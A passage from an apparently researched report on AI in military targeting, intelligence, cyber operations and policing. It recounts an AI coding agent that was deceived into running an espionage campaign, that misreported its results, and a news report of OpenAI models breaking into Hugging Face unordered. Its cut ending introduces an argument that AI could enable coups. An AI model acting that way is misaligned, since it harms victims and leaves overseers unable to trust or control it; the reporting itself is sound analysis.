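The figure of 20 reviewers is an assumption, and targets that staff had vetted before the war would need less time. A force could spend 29 minutes on each of 5,000 targets by putting 100 reviewers on duty, so short reviews are partly a staffing decision. Some reviews are much shorter than six minutes. An Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants.

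Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control as AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum decision time for autonomous lethal attacks. Such a law would need an exception for last-ditch defences such as Phalanx. Even with more time, a reviewer could still be misled by the information in the file.

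The value of human review depends partly on where the reviewer's information comes from. If a database still lists a building as a barracks years after it became a school, a reviewer who checks the machine's recommendation against the same database the machine used will confirm the mistake. Press reports blame outdated intelligence of this kind for an American strike that hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab during the 2026 war. A recent image or a report from someone who has seen the building would provide an independent check.

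Freedom to refuse is harder to observe. An officer who must justify rejections but not approvals has a reason to approve, as does one whose commander expects a certain number of strikes by morning. A 99% approval rate proves little, because it could result from either excellent recommendations or inattentive review. An army could distinguish the two by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test luggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

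### How often people defer to machines

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human or an AI, and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little leaned towards automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on AI could therefore make reviewers trust its advice more without improving their judgement.

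*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar task to compare US Army cadets at West Point with the general public. Each participant classified aircraft as friendly or enemy in ten scenarios. The researchers varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser's confidence was high or low, and whether the advice was right. A control group received no advice. Abandoning a correct answer to follow bad advice shows deference, and including a human adviser lets the researchers distinguish deference to machines from deference to any colleague. However, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer working through a machine-made target list sees the machine's answer first, which probably makes it harder to form an independent view.

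Kane and Chaudhry call automation bias well documented, but its strength depends heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online gig workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task, which in one case was to judge whether a criminal would reoffend. Three tested experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on suitable tasks. Trained officers may therefore defer to AI less than the general public does. But experts who have six minutes per target and a commander pressing them for quick decisions may still behave more like the gig workers.

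### Errors in fluent text

The danger of deferring to a machine depends on how often it is wrong. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 test of how often language models make things up. Models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions, and when asked about things that do not exist, they invented answers up to 94% of the time. These figures are a poor estimate of the error rate in targeting. The models tested date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have long replaced them. The test also made the models answer from memory, whereas targeting software can give a model documents to work from.

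How often a model is wrong also depends on how readily it declines to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its small models on short factual questions. The newer model got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older one got a similar share right, 24%, but it almost never declined and got 75% wrong.

Even a low error rate per claim can leave many files with errors. Suppose a model writes ten claims about a target and each has an independent 2% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. At 5,000 targets a day, more than 900 files would contain a false claim. A reviewer with under six minutes per file would have about 35 seconds to check each claim.

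Kane and Chaudhry worry that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets will make operators too deferential. This is plausible because people who give precise details usually have grounds for them. A scout who reports a position to the nearest metre, for example, has probably measured it. A language model can produce exact digits and confident prose whether or not its sources support them. This argument rests on how the models work, and experiments with officers would be needed to measure the size of the effect. Kane and Chaudhry also expect the opposite problem, that operators who have seen a model fail unpredictably will stop using it even where it is reliable.

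### What the law asks of the attacker

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people, above all on those who plan or decide on an attack. Its main targeting rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the core principles as binding.

Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

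Recognition software can help with distinction, but the protocol sets no confidence score above which a probable fighter becomes a lawful target. It requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Proportionality is harder to delegate to software. The advantage of destroying a bridge depends on what the commander plans to do next, which aerial images don't show, and there is no agreed formula for weighing that advantage against civilian lives.

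The duty to take precautions applies to the review itself. A force that had 100 qualified reviewers and used only 20 might struggle to argue that it did everything feasible, although what is feasible depends partly on military circumstances. The duty to call off an attack is difficult to meet with a weapon that has no radio link. A commander can partly compensate by restricting the weapon's area and flight time, so that the situation has little chance to change before the weapon strikes.

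If an attack is unlawful, the state is responsible for it, whatever software its forces used. Individual guilt is harder to establish because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The engineers who trained a model, the officer who chose its threshold, the analyst who approved the target and the commander who ordered the operation may each have acted in good faith with only part of the information. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but this rule does not extend to software, because software cannot commit a crime.

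The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does. Critics reply that a commander who launches an unpredictable weapon can be held responsible for that choice. Their reply is convincing if the commander knew the weapon was unpredictable, but much less so if the developer had described it as reliable. There is also a risk that blame will fall on the analyst who pressed the button, even though the analyst may have had the least power to change the outcome.

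### Human error and the cost of delay

People without AI also attack the wrong targets. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

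Ramos thinks that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He still opposes letting machines decide in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His experience supports using AI for advice more strongly than it supports keeping decisions with humans, because the human judgement he wants to keep failed that day. But it also shows how clear responsibility can be when one person weighs the evidence and gives the order.

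Slow decisions also carry risks. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, and troops under attack cannot wait half an hour for a review. Joseph Votel, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that he favours AI in target selection because it searches large amounts of data much faster than people can. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. The same software can go from supporting the process to controlling it if it produces more recommendations and no reviewers are added.

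A fair comparison of targeting with and without AI has to include the number of strikes as well as the error rate. Suppose a force without AI strikes 100 targets a day and gets 10% wrong, while an AI-assisted force strikes 1,000 a day and gets 3% wrong. The error rate falls by more than two-thirds, but wrong strikes rise from 10 a day to 30. The AI-assisted force might still do less harm overall if the extra strikes shortened the war enough.

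## AI in intelligence work and cyber operations

Officers who review targets rely on information from intelligence services, which now use AI themselves. An agency collects material, such as satellite images, intercepted messages or spies' reports. Its staff then translate and sort the material, analyse what looks useful, judge what it means and deliver the result to someone who can act on it. Most public information about AI in these steps comes from speeches and budget hearings, where officials have reason to make their agencies sound up to date.

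### What AI does at each step

A satellite can photograph only a small part of the Earth at once, so collecting images starts with deciding where to point it. *Testimony of VADM Frank D Whitworth* described AI-assisted scheduling of satellites at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for satellite images and maps, which Whitworth then directed. If a model detects new vehicles at an airfield, for example, such software could propose a closer look on the next pass.

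Sorting has become urgent because the volume of material is growing faster than agencies can add staff. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, expected the data intake of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, or grow by at least 20% a year. NGA's analysts use object-recognition models from the Maven programme to decide which images to examine first. The CIA's roughly 300 AI projects in 2025 included translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

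Some finished analysis now reaches readers without passing through an analyst. In June 2025 Whitworth said that NGA was labeling such products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Readers can tell from the label whether software interpreted the image or only distributed the product. Although the software sends these reports out without review, it only informs the commanders who read them.

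In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was already circulating fully machine-made products in 2025, although Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) suggested that the CIA's report was the first by any agency. Outsiders do not know the CIA report's subject or accuracy, so they cannot tell how hard the task was.

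Ellis said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help draft key judgements, an agency's statements of what it believes. Drafting and thinking are hard to separate because an analyst who edits a machine's draft sees the machine's answer before forming their own, as does a reviewer with a machine-made target list. Whitworth thought a person might need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and navigation safety. Algorithms still interpret context less well than analysts do, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Ellis nevertheless expects CIA officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

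The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency wants some information to reach analysts in minutes instead of hours, but secrecy rules can delay delivery for much longer. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a small trial of software that helps decide how secret information is, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Classifying information too strictly keeps it from allies who need it. Josh Wallin, a researcher at a Washington think tank, warned that the software might also release something sensitive, or many individually harmless facts from which an adversary could piece together a secret.

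### Cheap reading and mass collection

In *Opening Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026), the director of the NSA, told Congress that the agency constantly develops AI tools, but he did not say what they do. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and can store far more messages than its staff could read, so language models could matter more to an agency of this kind than to any other.

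Stored messages used to be useful mainly when an analyst already had a name, number or keyword to search for. A language model can read every message, so an analyst can ask which officials have complained about missing missile parts without knowing who they are. If an agency held a billion messages, one analyst spending 30 seconds on each and working 1,800 hours a year would need about 4,600 years to read them. If the messages averaged 200 word fragments and a small model cost 10 cents per million fragments, the model could read them all for $20,000.

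The agency can repeat the exercise whenever it has a new question. Messages that nobody would have paid to read when they came in may be worth reading five years later, so the agency has a reason to collect more messages and keep them longer. A government can apply the same reasoning to its own population's messages.

Automated reading also produces false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of the billion messages matter, and that the model catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Analysts would receive 990 useful messages among about a million useless ones. A slower, better model could check the flagged messages first, but analysts would not see any useful ones that the second model wrongly rejected.

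### Warning, intentions and forecasts

Better collection and sorting of intelligence should improve warning of an attack, because an attacker has to move troops, fuel and ammunition, but it reveals much less about what the opponent intends. In early October 1973 Israeli military intelligence saw Egyptian forces massing along the Suez Canal and judged that they were probably on exercise. Egypt attacked on 6 October. More pictures might not have helped, since an army preparing a large exercise looks much like one preparing an attack. Intercepted communications cannot reveal a decision that a leader has not yet made, and a leader who knows that software is used to monitor troop movements can stage misleading ones.

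AI can also forecast events directly. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) wrote that models had become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. That comparison depends on who counts as an expert. In October 2025, an elite group of human forecasters still outperformed the best model on the Forecasting Research Institute's test, though developers have released much stronger models since.

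A forecaster can be accurate on average and still fail to warn of rare events. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a crisis between two rivals turns into war in one month out of a hundred, a forecaster who says 1% every month scores a nearly perfect 0.0099 without ever warning that war is likely. Surprise attacks are also too rare to provide many test cases, and attackers hide the evidence. The OpenAI paper's finding therefore supports using AI on routine questions more than it supports trusting AI to predict surprise attacks.

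### Spying in networks and disabling them

Spying and sabotage in computer networks both begin with unauthorised access. A spy collects intelligence by copying information, and does best if the victim never notices. A saboteur stops a network, or the machinery connected to it, from working. The Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Sabotage, unlike spying, is a use of force, which a state can employ as brute force or as coercion.

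Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, made a similar distinction about the war with Iran and the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He said the NSA provided intelligence and Cyber Command delivered "cyber effects". In *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026), Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said planners had built such effects into these operations from the beginning. Neither man said what AI contributed, so the operations are not evidence that AI made American cyberattacks more powerful.

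AI can search software for flaws, write code, map an unfamiliar network and sort stolen files. Sorting is especially useful to spies, who often steal more than they can read. Sabotaging machinery usually requires detailed knowledge of particular equipment, so general skill with office networks probably helps less. The CIA recently raised its Center for Cyber Intelligence, which oversees covert hacking, to the rank of mission centre. Ellis credited the change with better access to priority targets, and the centre plans to use more AI.

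### Espionage run largely by an AI agent

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed the best-known case of AI-run espionage, in which a group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators had deceived the model into treating the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, from surveying networks to sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. At its busiest, the agent made several requests a second, far faster than human hackers could work.

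The attackers succeeded in only a few cases. The agent sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. Checking takes time and limits how much of an operation a state can safely delegate.

Outside security researchers doubted parts of Anthropic's account. The company did not publish the technical traces that would have let others look for the same intruders, and it gave little public evidence for blaming China. The 80 to 90% figure is the company's own estimate and does not show which tasks mattered most. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. It is a little odd that a state would run a secret operation through an American company, whose staff could watch it and close the accounts, as they eventually did. The group may have thought the best available model was worth the risk.

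Later cases suggest that an attacker does not need a state's resources. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that an unidentified hacker had used Claude to steal tax and voter records from Mexican government agencies. Five months later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without anyone ordering them to. Both cases involved skills that a state's hackers could use, though neither was state espionage.

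### Faster attack, faster repair and open models

Anthropic could stop the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the internal numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it without an account that the developer could close.

Open models have become good at hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights in November 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The model therefore failed about twice as many tasks as it otherwise would have, but it still scored far above its predecessor's 33%. The test doesn't measure how often the model could break into real networks,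 which have defenders. But the result suggests that filtering training data slows the spread of hacking skills without stopping it.

American companies restrict access to their models' strongest cyber abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would at first offer these abilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The Cipher Brief cites estimates that open Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, restricting access gives defenders about that much time.

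Defenders are using the same abilities. Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic announced in April 2026, uses an unreleased model to help secure critical software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws. The Stack reported that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had developed a blueprint for using AI agents in national cyber defence, though the agency's director gave few details.

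Finding a software flaw faster helps defenders only if someone also installs the repair. Suppose attackers and defenders each need 100 days to find a flaw, and defenders then need 10 days to write a repair and 60 to install it everywhere. The flaw is open to attack for 70 days. If AI cuts both the search and the writing to one day each, the flaw is open for 61 days, because installation still takes 60. Defenders do much better if they get the strongest models first and repair software before they release it. They do worse if AI finds so many flaws at once that repairs queue up.

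Organisations install security updates at very different speeds. A cloud company can update its servers in hours, but a water plant may have to shut down equipment to do it. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, with hospitals and water plants among those at risk. Some of the signatories sell security products, but intelligence agencies had also estimated in June that such attacks were months away, as NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reported. In the short run, attackers probably gain most against organisations that update slowly. Faster repair also hurts state hackers, who depend on flaws nobody else has found and will lose them sooner.

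### Weaknesses in the cryptography now in use

New cryptography cannot protect messages that an opponent has already recorded. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive US government networks on 2 December 2026 to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The NSA's second reason for urgency was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use.

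Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards. Both companies moved their own switch to those standards forward by years, to the first half of 2027. According to press coverage quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), British officials also confirmed the discovery.

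Outsiders' guesses centre on elliptic curves, which secure much of the web. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that ordinary computers might be able to attack 256-bit curves more easily than expected. The security expert Bruce Schneier passed on a source's claim that one such curve, P-256, was broken, but noted that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense. They often call a method broken if it takes much less work to defeat than its designers intended, even if the attack remains impractical.

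The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a discovery cut that to 2¹⁰⁰, a computer performing 2⁵⁰ steps a second, about a million billion, would need about 36 million years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, a thousand such computers would need 12 days. The actual number of steps is secret. "No immediate threat" fits the first case better, but Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect attacks to improve.

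The replacements are also open to doubt. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature method not yet in use. In November the company published results that it said "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the kind of mathematics behind some of the new standards. Outside cryptographers saw no threat to anything in use, and the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its standards. The sensible precaution is to build systems that let operators quickly replace one method with another.

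### What the findings mean for stored traffic

The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted messages, hoping to decrypt them later. These archives become more valuable if the findings weaken the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. An agency that recorded this exchange could then work out the key and read the messages. A weakness that affected only digital signatures would let an attacker forge documents or software updates, but not read old messages.

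Even a practical attack might not decrypt a whole archive, because modern systems usually agree on a new key for each session and an agency may have to attack every session separately. If each attack cost a million dollars, the agency would target only a few ambassadors. If the cost fell to one dollar, it could decrypt almost everything and have a language model process the text, which would solve the old problem of collecting more than analysts can read.

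How long a secret must last matters more to the agencies sending it than the date they switch encryption methods. A message sent in 2029 that must stay secret for twenty years needs encryption that holds until 2049. An executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2030 to replace key agreement in their most important systems, until 2031 for signatures and until 2035 for everything else. According to Soghoian, NIST has said it will soon set a faster timetable for retiring the older methods.

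The NSA has a conflict of interest, because it protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. It learned of the weaknesses before the public did, and could in principle use them to read other states' stored traffic while American systems move to safer encryption. Soghoian raises the possibility that the agency already knew of the weaknesses, but no public evidence establishes that it did, or that it has exploited them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The agency is also considering requiring security clearances for such work and a first look at significant findings.

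OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite in their joint statement, argues that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. Anthropic's pause began in October 2026. If Chinese developers are three to seven months behind, they could have models capable of similar work between January and May 2027. They may need longer, because that estimate compares public models and unreleased models found the weaknesses, but even a two-year lag would end before the first federal deadline.

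## AI in policing, surveillance and political control

States also use force, and the threat of it, on the people they govern. Police use brute force when they drag a demonstrator into a van, and the state coerces people who stay at home because they expect arrest. The threat of arrest used to be weaker for people in a large march, because police could not identify most of them. Software that can identify them makes the threat more credible, even if police arrest no more people than before.

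### Enforcement and repression

In lawful enforcement, police act on a published law that binds everyone, have grounds to suspect the particular person they stop, and answer to courts that can rule against them. Repression is the use of the same powers to keep people from opposing their rulers. Reading the law is not always enough to tell the two apart, because a legislature can make protest a crime, and a government can prosecute tax offences only when its critics commit them.

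Face recognition makes it harder for outsiders to distinguish criminal investigation from political surveillance. Police can compare a murder suspect's picture from a shop camera with a database of licence photos, then run pictures of a march through the same software. The hardest case is a murder suspect who joins the march, because the software has to examine every marcher's face to find him. The search also gives the police a list of protesters unless the software discards the faces that don't match.

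In a case before a court in Maine, two women who had watched and filmed immigration agents are suing the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). They filed the suit in February 2026, after one of them recorded an agent talking about "a little database". OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026) reports that the acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had told Congress that no database was tracking US citizens. The women replied that if he was right, agents were lying about a watchlist to intimidate observers. Such threats can deter people even if there is no watchlist.

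The women asked for an immediate ban on collecting observers' biometric data and on threatening to put observers on a watchlist (*Order denying TRO*, 2026). The judge refused in March because he found the request too broad, though he wrote that the case raised serious constitutional issues. Law & Crime also reports an allegation that DHS revoked a Minnesota observer's fast-track border clearance days after an agent identified her with a face scan.

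### From a face to an arrest

Police work of this kind has five steps: identify a person, link the records about them, rank them against others, locate them and act. In the first step, a recognition model turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers. The model is built so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. The software compares the new list with the stored ones and reports any that are close enough. Larger databases produce more false matches. If two different people match with probability *f* and the database holds *N* faces, a search produces *N* × *f* false matches on average.

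Linking joins records about the same person that different agencies hold under different spellings and numbers. DHS ran the records of more than 60 million voters through a linked system called SAVE and flagged 21,000 people, about 0.035%, as potential noncitizens. A federal judge found the system unlawful in June 2026, according to OPB's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026). A prototype from Clearview AI, a face-search company that ICE has hired, could start from a face and research the person's online identity, background and associates, according to Kimery's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (2026). The same research might take a detective days, so police used to reserve it for serious suspects.

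Authorities use rankings to determine who gets their attention. Cushing (2026), in *border patrol*, describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity. The units pass leads to local police, who pull over drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. Ranking can do serious harm even without an arrest. According to Asia Times, a self-learning system at the Dutch tax authority wrongly penalised thousands of families, some of whom lost custody of their children. Rankings can also be self-reinforcing, because police find more offences where the software sends them and then add those offences to its data.

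Number-plate readers, phone data and travel bookings help locate people. AI has helped least with the last step, since an officer still has to stop the person. A police force that speeds up the first four steps therefore gets more leads than it can follow up, unless it hires more officers or recruits other forces to help.

### ICE's app and Palantir's software

ICE agents began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app, in May 2025. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app sends the picture to a service built for checking travellers at the border. If nothing matches, the agent photographs the person's fingerprints and the app searches the government's largest biometric database. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* collects the internal documents about the app. People cannot decline the scan, and DHS keeps the pictures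 for 15 years, including those of citizens and of people who match nothing.

Agents had used the app about 100,000 times by February 2026. It draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have scanned American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). A related app for local police shows officers whether to contact ICE to detain the person or let them go. ICE plans to offer its own version to local forces, and more than 1,000 agencies could receive it.

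The best-documented error comes from a border official's testimony, reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The app gave two different names for one detained woman, both wrong. AI Incident Database (2026) places the case in Oregon in about October 2025. One case cannot establish an error rate, but ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status, and an agent who believes that has little reason to look at a passport or driving licence that contradicts the app.

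Palantir, which also built the Maven Smart System, supplies software for the other steps. In April 2025 ICE gave it a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, which is meant to help choose whom to deport first, record who leaves voluntarily and manage each case until removal. ICE also uses mapping software to find what it calls "target-rich" locations, where undocumented immigrants are statistically likely to be. According to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026), court records from the Maine case show that ICE's records on a person can be used in border screening. An entry that an agent makes at a demonstration could therefore affect how someone is screened the next time they travel abroad.

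Illinois and Chicago have sued over the app. They argue that the law limits when agents may collect biometrics inside the country and that DHS has ignored those limits, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. A ruling in another case may restrict the app indirectly. Matthews (2026) reports in *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* that in October 2026 a federal judge barred agents in and around Los Angeles from stopping people merely because they look Latino. This should also reduce scans made without grounds, but the order is preliminary and the government has appealed. Kimery (2026) reports in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that some members of Congress want to go further and require explicit authorisation for any federal biometric system.

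### Watchlists in Britain

British police mostly use face recognition by parking a van with cameras in a busy street and comparing passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. The software deletes faces that don't match anyone on the list. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 it scanned about 3.1 million faces, made 962 arrests and recorded 10 false alerts. Eight of the false alerts were for Black people, which is worrying even though the sample is small.

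Courts shaped these rules. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Immigration officers are now adopting it too. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that their agency set rules on watchlists, police cooperation and accuracy thresholds in October 2026.

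London's low error rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of ICE's app, because the app searches a database of a very different size. If the London watchlists held 15,000 faces, the software made about 46 billion comparisons and got one in 4.6 billion wrong. At that rate, searching 1.2 billion images would produce a false match in about one of every four scans. The app's true rate could be much lower if it searches only some of those images or applies a stricter threshold, but it could also be higher because agents take pictures in the street at awkward angles. The calculation mainly shows why searching a short list of named suspects is safer than searching everyone on file.

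### China's platforms

Chinese police have gone furthest in linking surveillance, automated flagging and detention. They use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, a region where the state has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's phone app in 2019 and found that it prompted officers to investigate people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their front door. According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training" camps and formally arrested or detained another 706.

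No one can calculate an error rate from these figures, because most of the flagged people had committed no offence that a court could have tested. Unlike the women in Maine, they could not sue and expect an independent judge. The platform did not need advanced AI. Much of it matched records and applied simple rules, and the state supplied the camps and the officers.

Language models can read material that such rules miss, including the free text of police reports and online posts. Several Chinese police forces announced in 2025 that they had installed models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning an account that it linked to a Chinese government body. The user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for software that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs and other people deemed high-risk.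 OpenAI did not establish that anyone built the software. The request is good evidence of what some officials want, but little is known about how well Chinese police can use language models.

### What face recognition did to unrest in China

Statistical evidence exists on face recognition, an older technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest led Chinese local governments to buy it, and whether the purchases reduced later unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security agencies and face-recognition companies. They compared prefectures, a level of government below the province.

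Police who expect unrest may buy software before it starts, so a simple comparison of unrest and purchases could mislead. The economists therefore also looked at unrest that depended on the weather, which is unrelated to police budgets. For example, a thunderstorm can keep a local crowd at home on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China. The economists used an algorithm to choose the most useful predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations.

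Unrest led police to buy more AI. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the simple comparison and by 0.35 to 0.38 in the weather-based one. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol.

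To measure the effect of police AI on later unrest, Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest rose in different prefectures when the weather favoured protest. One standard deviation more police AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. Combining AI with more cameras cut it by at least half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also had no significant effect, which makes it less likely that well-run local governments explain the result.

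The evidence for this second effect is weaker than for the first. Although the weather was random, the AI purchases were not, so prefectures that bought more AI may have differed in ways the study could not measure. The main estimate is also not statistically significant at the 5% level in two of its four versions.

The study supports the claim that the technology damps surges of protest, but does not establish that face recognition lowered unrest overall. In average weather, police AI alone was associated with almost no difference in unrest, and AI combined with cameras was associated with more of it. In the baseline version, a one-standard-deviation increase in the combination is associated with a change in unrest of 0.25 − 0.57*w*, where *w* is how far the weather favours protest, in standard deviations above average. The combination is therefore associated with less unrest only when *w*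 exceeds about 0.43. The positive 0.25 term may simply reflect police buying equipment for places prone to unrest. The study does not show whether protest surges shrank because police arrested organisers or because people stayed away out of fear.

Beraja and colleagues find that repression helped China's AI industry, though they do not claim that the country's stability rests mainly on AI. Within two years of a first contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software, including commercial products, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. A follow-up paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after domestic unrest. Their institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time, but the imports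 may not have been the cause, since a government already turning repressive would also want to buy such software.

### Rulers and the people who can refuse

Chinese police who bought AI still needed officers, and officers can disobey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers declined, and the coup collapsed within days. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this check:

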